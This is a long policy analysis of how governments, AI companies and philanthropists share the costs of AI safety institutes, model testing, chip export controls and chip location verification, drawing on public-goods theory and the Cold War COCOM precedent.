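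Foundation money could make governments either more willing to pay or less. Once the body exists, a ministry can see what it does and may find it easier to defend a contribution, and the foundations might offer their later grants as a match. But a government that sees foundations paying the bills has one less reason to contribute. Calling the funding "interim" helps only if the foundations say when their money will stop and are prepared to let the institution close. Otherwise, governments could reasonably assume that the foundations would keep paying.

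A fund could also offer its members something they cannot get elsewhere. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that states with leading AI companies could tie access to AI systems, computing power or a share of the profits to a country's compliance with safety rules. This would make part of the benefit excludable and give poorer states a private return on taking part. One of their options is a global AI development fund, which could draw on company profits or tax revenue. A charge on AI revenue would put more of the burden on the firms and states that create the risk than a formula based on GDP does, but it would need those states' consent. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful countries could use offers to share benefits to pressure weaker ones.

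The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by mostly Chinese institutions with contributors from several other countries, proposes a central role for the United Nations. It cites the secretary-general's report on ways of financing AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries, which considers only voluntary options. The UN has long experience of how governments behave when funding is voluntary. Its core funding has just had its worst year on record, and the United States, whose companies build many of the models that a safety fund would need to examine, cut its core payments by 87.2%.

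## Who pays for AI safety institutes and model evaluations

Governments fund AI safety mostly through their own institutes rather than a common fund. The budgets of these institutes are the closest equivalent in AI to NATO's figures on defence spending. Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does, though its economy is only about an eighth the size. The exploitation hypothesis predicts that the larger economy would bear a disproportionate share.

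### What governments spend

The last column of the table shows annual spending per million of GDP, in the country's own currency. Britain's 20 means £20 out of every £1 million, or 0.002% of GDP. The calculation uses rounded GDP figures for 2025. If a government announced one sum for several years, the column shows the yearly average, over five years for Canada, Singapore and India and over four for Australia, where budget measures usually span four years.

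| Government | Amount | What it covers | Per year | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m, 2025–26 | AI Security Institute | £66m | 22 |
| Britain | £240m, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | The same, before the October 2026 addition | £60m | 20 |
| United States | $11.0m, fiscal 2026 | Testing centre at NIST | $11.0m | 0.35 |
| United States | $28.0m, requested for fiscal 2027 | Testing centre at NIST | $28.0m | 0.9 |
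| United States | $55m, fiscal 2026 | All of NIST's AI research and measurement, including the centre | $55m | 1.8 |
| Canada | C$50m from 2024 | Institute and its research grants | C$10m | 3.1 |
| Singapore | S$50m from 2022 | Digital Trust Centre, which serves as the institute | S$10m | 13 |
| Australia | A$29.9m | Setting up an institute | A$7.5m | 2.7 |
| India | ₹205m from 2024 | "Safe and trusted AI" strand of the national AI programme | ₹41m | 0.1 |
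| European Union | €9.1m from 2025 | Outside help for the AI Office with testing | At most €9.1m | At most 0.5 |

The British figures come from the spending plans of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025). Gates and Szakal give the centre's budget and the request for 2027. The $55 million appears in a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, which put the centre's share at $10 million. The Canadian amount comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI.

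The entries do not all measure the same thing. Singapore's centre worked on trustworthy technology in general for two years before the government named it the country's AI safety institute. India's strand makes up about 0.2% of a programme that mostly funds computing power, start-ups and training. The EU entry leaves out the staff of the AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a testing body. The office's powers to inspect and fine companies took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the website veda.ng.

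Other countries organise the work in ways that make its budget hard to isolate. France's institute is a partnership of existing public bodies, and China's is a network of universities and research institutes, so the members pay much of the cost from their own budgets. Japan and South Korea house their institutes in larger technology agencies.

Britain accounts for roughly two-thirds of the annual spending in the table if the American entry is the centre's $11 million, and about half if it is NIST's $55 million.

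Olson and Zeckhauser tested the exploitation hypothesis by ranking NATO's members by income and by defence share. The same test on the six countries in the table, excluding the EU, gives a rank correlation of about −0.5 between GDP and the share of GDP spent, meaning that larger economies tend to spend a smaller share. But six countries are far too few for a correlation of this size to be statistically significant. India and Britain also have economies of almost equal size, and swapping their ranks would weaken the correlation to about −0.3.

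Britain has about an eighth of the wealth of the United States, and in the pure public good model a state that much poorer than its partner gives nothing. Yet Britain spends almost 90p a year per resident on its institute, while the United States spends about 3 cents per resident on its centre.

### The British plan and the October addition

Britain's lead was due to shrink. DSIT planned to cut the institute's funding from £66 million to £60 million in 2026–27 and hold it there for three more years, an amount meant to maintain current operations. With 2% inflation, the final year's £60 million would be worth £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices.

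In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, increasing its four-year plan by half. HM Treasury presented this as a total, so the effect on the annual budget depends on how ministers spread it. Spreading it over the last three years of the plan would raise the budget to £100 million a year, or about £33 per £1 million of GDP. Spending it all in one year would triple that year's budget to £180 million.

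The institute was one part of a package in which Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The items below are those that ministers described as security.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m |
| Biosecurity laboratory | £100m |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m |
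| Centre for finding weaknesses in infrastructure | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| Cyber security for hospitals, schools and councils | £24m |

These add up to £479 million, four times the sum for the institute. The agentic security unit clearly does AI safety work, since it is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and other countries could use what it learns about such incidents. Repairing a hospital's network does little for anyone abroad. Disease surveillance does help other countries, because an outbreak caught early in Britain may never reach them, but it would be worth paying for even if AI did not exist. A government could report the larger total to look generous or the institute's funding alone to look thrifty.

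### The American budget

The American centre's budget is so small that minor accounting choices can change the total by half. Gates and Szakal put it at $11.0 million for fiscal 2026, while Roll Call reported that Congress had provided up to $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million because it included a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. If the centre has to repay the loan in full, the loan mostly moves spending forward.

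The budget that requests the $28 million would expand the centre but otherwise shrink NIST. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which do measurement work, would fall by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House of Representatives' version of the spending bill would give the laboratories slightly less, $725.4 million. Congress is still negotiating, and the temporary law now financing the government expires on 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally fund agencies at the previous year's rate.

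Lack of money cannot explain the small sums. The bill that funds the centre provides $81.06 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The $28 million request is about 0.03% of that.

The House Science Committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, partly because of a House rule. Transformer reports that the rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is currently $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, called this amount insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew. A broader bill of his would also have authorised $100 million, but most Democrats rejected its provision overriding state AI laws.

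Supporters of the centre tend to argue for funding on the grounds of national advantage. The letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the research group FAR.AI, calls the work critical to "maintaining the United States' edge". Groups whose main concern is safety may have chosen that argument because they expected it to succeed.

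### What different counts do to the gap

The table compares the British plan, at 20 per million of GDP, with several ways of counting the American contribution.

| American spending counted | Amount per year | Per million of GDP | British share as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's allocation to the centre | $10m | 0.3 | 62 |
| Allocation and half of the loan | $15m | 0.5 | 41 |
| House Science Committee's bill | $20m | 0.6 | 31 |
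| Request for fiscal 2027 | $28m | 0.9 | 22 |
| All of NIST's AI work | $55m | 1.8 | 11 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100m | 3.2 | 6 |
| Amount needed to match Britain | $620m | 20 | 1 |

No count based on published institute budgets comes close to reversing the result. Even Obernolte's $100 million would have left the American share at a sixth of the British share, not counting the new British money.

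Headlines usually give a multi-year total for Britain and an annual figure for the United States, which can make the gap look larger than it is. At the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October, Britain's £240 million is about $322 million, or 29 times the US centre's 2026 budget. But Britain spends $80.5 million a year, about seven times that budget.

Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's money but a little over three times its staff. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026). It also gives research grants and buys a lot of computing power, so part of its budget pays for other people's work. The American centre, though small, employs some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once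 led OpenAI's alignment research.

Counting Canada's contribution raises a different problem. Its institute is a small government office that pays others to do most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, chooses projects by outside researchers, and the National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs projects that ministers direct. By late 2025 CIFAR had announced ten small grants and two longer collaborations, and the National Research Council had begun 13 projects. Some of this work, such as a project on fake evidence in Canadian courts, has mostly domestic value. A strategy published in June 2026 includes C$50 million to expand the institute, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. If that is new money for five years, Canada's annual spending will double to about C$6 per C$1 million of GDP,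 still under a third of Britain's rate.

### Secret work and other agencies

Much American government work on AI risk happens outside NIST. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic on a tool that detects attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. Transformer notes that the Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The budgets for this work are either secret or hard to separate from those of much larger programmes.

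To match Britain's share of GDP, the United States would need about $600 million a year in hidden spending on top of the centre's budget. American intelligence agencies together spend more than $100 billion a year, so this would take about 0.6% of their money, or less if the Energy Department paid part of it. That is possible, so the institute budgets alone cannot prove that the American government as a whole pays a smaller share than the British.

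Britain also does secret work. Its institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Any hidden British spending would raise the sum the United States has to match.

Not all secret spending adds to the public good, because an agency that finds a flaw in a widely used model may keep it for its own operations instead of telling the developer.

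### What companies spend

The largest omission is probably spending by AI companies, most of which are American. They test their own models, train them to refuse dangerous requests and employ many alignment researchers. A company with revenue of $30 billion that spent 2% of it on safety would spend $600 million, enough to raise American spending to the same share of GDP as Britain's.

Companies do not publish safety budgets on a common definition, and their promises are a poor guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team responsible, which OpenAI had since dissolved, never received anything near that amount. Companies could also inflate any figures they did publish by safetywashing, or presenting other work as safety work.

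It is unclear whether AI companies' spending on safety should count as a contribution by the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London and owned by a California company, and subscribers in India and Brazil help pay for OpenAI's safety work. The exploitation hypothesis is about what governments choose to spend, and American taxpayers did not choose this. NATO's defense spending figures similarly exclude what private companies, such as banks, pay for security.

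A finance ministry in a country with large AI developers may cut its own AI safety budget because it believes the companies are already doing the work. This would be a kind of free riding in which the state relies on firms instead of on other states. Relying on firms is risky because they tend to underinvest in safety, while a government tester can ask for tests that a company would rather skip.

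In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, started an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million for independent research. Donors have given more to individual testing organisations. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long and complex a task AI models can complete, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers large donations. This was more than a year of congressional funding for the American government's testing centre.

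### Chips and model credits

Some of the largest recent contributions are computing access rather than money. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing access for AI safety and security research in Britain, to be provided through British cloud companies at $50 million a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Much of it will support university groups, including the BOLD laboratory led by Oxford, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London. At October's exchange rate the annual amount is about £37 million, more than 60% of the AI Security Institute's planned budget. But none of it goes to the institute, so it should not be counted in estimates of what the government's own testers can afford.

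OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is also to receive £100 million from the government, but the two sums are not comparable. Suppose the laboratory uses £200 million of credits at list prices, and running the models costs the companies 40% of that, or £80 million. Suppose also that without the credits, the laboratory would have spent £30 million on AI models. The credits save it that £30 million and provide another £170 million of usage that it would not have bought at full price. If it values that extra usage at £60 million, the gift is worth £90 million to the laboratory. An account of the laboratory's funding could reasonably list the credits at £200 million (list price), £90 million (value to the laboratory) or £80 million (cost to the companies).

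Credits are also an extreme form of earmarking, because the recipient can spend them only on the donor's product, not on a biologist's salary or a competitor's model. This may not matter much to a laboratory that wants to use AI to detect diseases, but it would matter a great deal to a testing institute, which needs to examine every developer's models and be free to publish unfavorable findings.

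Nvidia also benefits from its gift. Researchers who learn to run safety tests on its chips will probably keep using them, and because Nvidia sells to nearly every AI developer, it gains when governments feel confident enough to let the industry grow. These motives need not make the work less useful to others, since a published method for controlling AI agents helps a developer in Seoul whatever Nvidia's reasons for donating.

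Corporate gifts could give the British government a reason to spend less of its own money. Nvidia's pledge did not visibly reduce public funding, as the Treasury announced the extra £120 million for its institute ten days later. But ministers had probably settled the Budget's main sums before the pledge, and any effect would appear in later years, when the institute asks for more computing power.

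### Who pays for the joint work

The international network of institutes works mainly by dividing tasks among its members. They pay their own staff and choose which tasks to take on. Canada and Australia lead its research on AI-generated fakes, and Singapore and Britain have led its tests of models in different languages. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, all languages that many of its residents speak, and hosted the network's third meeting in Vancouver.

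The arrangement resembles ITER, the fusion project whose members mostly contribute components instead of cash. It suits governments that would struggle to get their parliaments to approve payments to an international body, and a contribution in Telugu is useful to India at no extra cost to Canada. But nobody is responsible for tests that no member wants, which a network with its own budget could commission.

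Cash pledges have followed the same pattern. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, to be spent through its own institute, and Australia promised money through its national science agency. The American government promised $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, which it closed the following year after a change of president. All of these contributions were earmarked, and the donors largely controlled them.

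Britain pays for much of the *International AI Safety Report*, including the secretariat's staff, while the governments and organisations that nominated advisers mainly contribute the advisers' time. The report costs Britain much less than testing does, because a report needs editors, meetings and a small team of writers, while an institute needs large amounts of computing power and engineers whom companies are trying to hire. One state can therefore pay most of the report's cost fairly easily, much as a few European governments covered the American share of the IPCC's budget.

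The Alignment Project, run by Britain's institute, is the closest of the joint efforts to a pooled fund. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By early 2026 it had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Canada's institute signed a C$1 million partnership with the British institute in July 2025 to support alignment research. That is roughly £540,000, or 2% of the enlarged fund and about a tenth of OpenAI's contribution.

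Canada gets the published results of all 60 projects for the price of perhaps one or two, and might have got them for nothing. This suggests that it paid to get a say in the choice of projects, a closer relationship with the British testers, or grants for its own universities. OpenAI also has a private reason to pay, since it can use any method that works. Depending on developers is risky for the other funders, because a company that gives a fifth of the money could discourage projects that would embarrass it, even if it never asks.

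The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly agreed to create it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The panel relies on the UN's secretariat, and the assembly did not give it a large budget of its own, so members' regular dues pay for part of the work. A state that opposes the panel therefore helps fund it, and can stop only by falling into arrears, as the United States has. The panel also competes with the *International AI Safety Report* for some of the same experts. Two reports can serve different readers, but if scientific assessment is a best-shot good, the second adds less than the first, and the money might do more in a testing programme.

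### Whether low spenders use the high spenders' results

British taxpayers have paid for tests that protect Americans, at least for some models. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the American centre had found. The British tests made these models safer for everyone who uses them, and a large share of those users are in the United States.

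The comparison probably understates the American centre's work, because developers may leave confidential results out of their public documents. The centre's discovery of the ChatGPT Agent flaws also protected British users at American expense. Since the June 2026 order against publishing its reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre found less or only disclosed less.

Software is an easier case because a government that adopts Inspect, Britain's free evaluation tool, saves money at no cost to Britain. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point. If other governments spent little only because of such savings, their low spending would not be a concern.

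The American government is free riding on British test results only if it spent less because of them, and there is little sign that it did. In Roll Call's account of the committee debate, lawmakers disagreed about how much money the centre needed, and both the chairman and the sponsor wanted more than the bill offered. No one in that account cites British testing as a reason to spend less. A ceiling on spending bills and a dispute over state laws are enough to explain why the figure stayed at $20 million.

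Britain's AI safety institute may have encouraged American spending. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that it would be good for the American government to be able to do what the British institute does, since the leading developers are American. If legislators agree, a strong foreign institute makes a domestic one seem more valuable. One researcher's remark is only slight evidence, but there is even less evidence that the British institute discouraged American spending.

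The clearest dependence is Britain's on the United States, which spends less. Britain pays the most for testing, but the models belong to American companies, and British testers lost access to them in September 2026. American officials could have made Britain's spending useless for as long as they liked. An institute's budget is therefore a better measure of what its government pays than of what the institute can produce.

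Congress's decision on the 2027 budget will be the first chance to see how the United States responds to the larger British institute. If the United States is free riding, the extra £120 million should make legislators less willing to grant the centre's $28 million. A low figure would not be enough to show free riding, because the administration also wants to cut the rest of NIST and the House has already agreed to smaller laboratory budgets. A high figure would be more informative, since American spending would have risen despite those cuts and the free results available from London.

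## Who bears the cost of controlling and verifying AI chips

The bill that funds the American testing centre also funds chip controls. The Senate's draft would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports and investigates smuggling, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is almost 15 times the $28 million requested for the centre and more than double BIS's $191 million in fiscal 2025. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS also polices many exports unrelated to AI.

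Enforcement is one of the smaller costs of controlling chips. Most of the burden falls on companies that lose sales, which governments don't record as spending. Chip controls also provoke retaliation and disputes with allies, and these are even harder to put a price on.

### The supply chain

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. The table shows where the main suppliers are based for each stage of production, and what China can use if they refuse to sell.

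| Stage | Main suppliers | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States (Nvidia, AMD) | Huawei and other Chinese designers |
| Lithography, which prints circuits on silicon | Netherlands (ASML) | Older ASML machines; none for the most advanced type |
| Other equipment and materials | Japan (Tokyo Electron, makers of light-sensitive chemicals) and the United States | Chinese suppliers, for some steps |
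| Fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | SMIC, using older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) and the United States | Chinese memory makers, some way behind |

A Chinese factory can't make its own advanced chips if it lacks any stage of production, so a refusal by the only supplier at one stage can be enough to stop it. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship them to China. In this case one country's effort protects all the others, as with a best-shot good.

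When several suppliers can replace one another, export controls follow the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the total. Suppose Chinese factories spend $9 billion a year on a machine that three countries supply equally. If two of them stop selling, the third may take all the orders. The first two would then lose $3 billion each in annual sales, the third would gain $6 billion, and China would lose nothing. In an ordinary weakest-link case, a state that does little gains nothing from its partners' effort, but with export controls it can gain a great deal by taking their sales, so the temptation to hold out is stronger.

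Controls on finished chips can fail at many more points, because the chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers in several countries. Any of those countries can profit by re-exporting the chips or renting them out. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. A government on one of these routes bears few of the costs of the controls and may gain data centres, jobs and tax revenue from their evasion.

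### Lost sales

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At that rate, the company would forgo $9.6 billion a year in sales, about 23 times the proposed BIS budget. American controls are not the only cause, because Beijing had also been restricting imports, and about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for its approval. Nvidia may also be able to use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers, which would reduce the loss.

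The American government gives up revenue too. Under the H200 sales arrangement, it charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion, it brought in $600 million in one quarter, more than BIS would get in a year.

The Netherlands could bear a much heavier burden for its size. An American bill, the MATCH Act, would bar the Dutch company ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that this puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. ASML keeps about half of its revenue after production costs, so the loss could reach $4.5 billion. If that is the loss for one year, it equals about 0.35% of Dutch GDP, compared with the 0.002% or so of GDP that Britain spends on its AI Security Institute.

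The United States bears a smaller cost as a share of GDP, even on a high estimate. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. If the United States lost half of that as profit, the cost would be about 0.08% of GDP. The exploitation hypothesis predicts the opposite, that larger countries bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

These figures are upper limits, since other customers would buy some of the machines and chips. They also measure losses to companies rather than to countries, and many of ASML's shareholders live outside the Netherlands. But a Dutch minister deciding whether to support a control will still think about ASML's engineers and suppliers near Eindhoven.

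### Retaliation

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said that his government still had "many options".

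China can retaliate against the state that imposed a chip control, or against a smaller ally that it expects to give way sooner. An ally that joins the controls late may therefore be free riding, in the hope that China will retaliate against others first, or it may be more vulnerable to retaliation.

### The controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 with controls on some of their own equipment. The United States regulates chip exports from Taiwan and South Korea more directly, because it claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

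American policy has since tightened and then loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it began considering H200 sales to China case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term without weakening China's effort to build its own chips.

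The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main parts:

- A supplier needs a licence for chips that it knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is 12 million on the American scale of chip performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them.
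- Companies need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient belongs to a qualifying company with headquarters in the United States.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both houses have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

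The allies are less aligned than they were in 2023. The MATCH Act would give them 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch government is resisting it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the measure may slip to next year. Its sponsors have a reasonable point, since controls on American toolmakers achieve little if a Japanese or Dutch company can supply a substitute. The Dutch position is also reasonable, because the United States was licensing H200s for China a few weeks before this dispute and is now asking the Dutch to give up far more in proportion to their economy.

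### How many chips get through

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so analysts start from the cases prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many went undetected.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Up to late 2026 | Chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts |

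The first range comes from *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), which announced a study by CNAS, a Washington think tank. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all China's AI computing power. Nearly 300,000 of those rest on indictments and investigative reporting, so more than half of the median is inferred. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which would supply roughly a million H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking.

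Trade records offer a partial check on chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

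Renting may matter more than smuggling from now on. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres and 7% from smuggling. Before the November rule, such renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

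Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to tell legal chip rental from smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. An Nvidia audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

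Underfunding is part of the problem. As recently as 2024, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. But the Megaspeed case suggests that a larger budget would not have been enough. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department put off sanctions for months and paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after the story became public. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, had directed the writing of the November rule.

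Rhodium estimates that robust enforcement could greatly increase the United States' lead over China in computing power. If the United States stopped smuggling, closed off remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, its lead in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how quickly China expands its own production. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Rhodium's range allows for both views, because enforcement would widen the lead for a few years but might not preserve it after that.

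### COCOM

Western governments ran a similar system throughout the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) kept lists of goods that its members agreed not to sell to the Soviet bloc or China. It grew to 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each government licensed and policed its own exporters, and a member could make an exception to the strictest list only if every other member agreed.

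COCOM had both of the weaknesses that chip controls have today. In the best-known case of cheating, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and control equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The machines, sold between 1982 and 1984, cost about $17 million, and American estimates of what the navy would have to spend in response were in the billions of dollars. A later Norwegian police inquiry found signs that companies in other member states had made similar sales.

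Non-member countries also caused trouble. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and in Sweden, which was not a member, seized parts of a powerful American computer that smugglers had sent through South Africa on its way to the Soviet Union.

The United States used both threats and rewards to keep the system together. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed it to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents granted exceptions instead. After the Toshiba affair, Congress barred imports from the guilty companies for three years. A 1985 law rewarded non-members that had comparable controls by letting them import American technology on easier terms, and Switzerland, Austria and Finland were among those that benefited. This was a side payment, a private benefit that persuades a state to take part in something it would otherwise avoid. Issuing licences faster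 cost the United States little.

Scholars disagree about how much the pressure achieved. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), emphasised Europe's dependence on American aid in the early years. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) gives more weight to the allies' own agreement. In his account, they accepted controls on goods with clear military uses but resisted American attempts to damage the Soviet economy as a whole. They cooperated best when the United States kept the lists short and followed its own rules, and discipline weakened in the 1970s when the United States itself asked for many exceptions.

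On that evidence, the H200 licences probably made it harder to get allies to align their export controls. COCOM's members also had less to lose, because they traded fairly little with the Soviet bloc. China is one of the largest customers for Dutch and Japanese chip equipment, so compensation would have to be worth much more than faster licences. The MATCH Act relies on a threat instead of compensation.

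Studies of COCOM also tried to measure lost sales. In 1987, a panel of the American National Academies estimated that national security export controls had a short-run cost to the US economy of about $9.3 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The estimate is rough but in the same range as the possible Dutch loss today.

### Who pays for verification

Research on verifying where chips are and how they are being used is a separate good from the controls themselves. Designing a reliable method is a best-shot good, but installing it is closer to a weakest-link good, because smugglers will look for chips that lack it.

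The most developed method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets its answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A smuggler cannot make the answer arrive faster than light allows. The remaining way to cheat is to steal the chip's secret digital key and put a stand-in near the server, so the key must be secure.

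In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a comparison of five ways to check chips' locations, in which only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. His team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly found that a software version of delay-based checks would be feasible and relatively cheap.

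Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little unless we know who is using it, since a server in Singapore could be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is strong for rented chips but weaker for smuggled ones, where the location itself is the offence. Location checks would therefore help with smuggling, the part of the problem that the Institute for Progress expected to shrink to 7%.

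Finding out what a chip is doing requires tamper-resistant monitoring, such as a sealed module that records how much computation the chip has done and signs the record so that nobody can alter it. An international agreement would need something like this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. According to the paper, checking compliance will probably need international cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global. Tamper-resistant monitoring is much less mature than location checks, and both sides would have to trust that the module contained no back door.

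Philanthropists have paid for a large part of this work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided $55 million to set up CSET in 2019, though the centre studies many other subjects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy have both offered grants for hardware that can prove how it is being used. Nvidia has developed its own optional location software. No one has published a total for these sums, but they are certainly tiny compared with the chip sales at stake.

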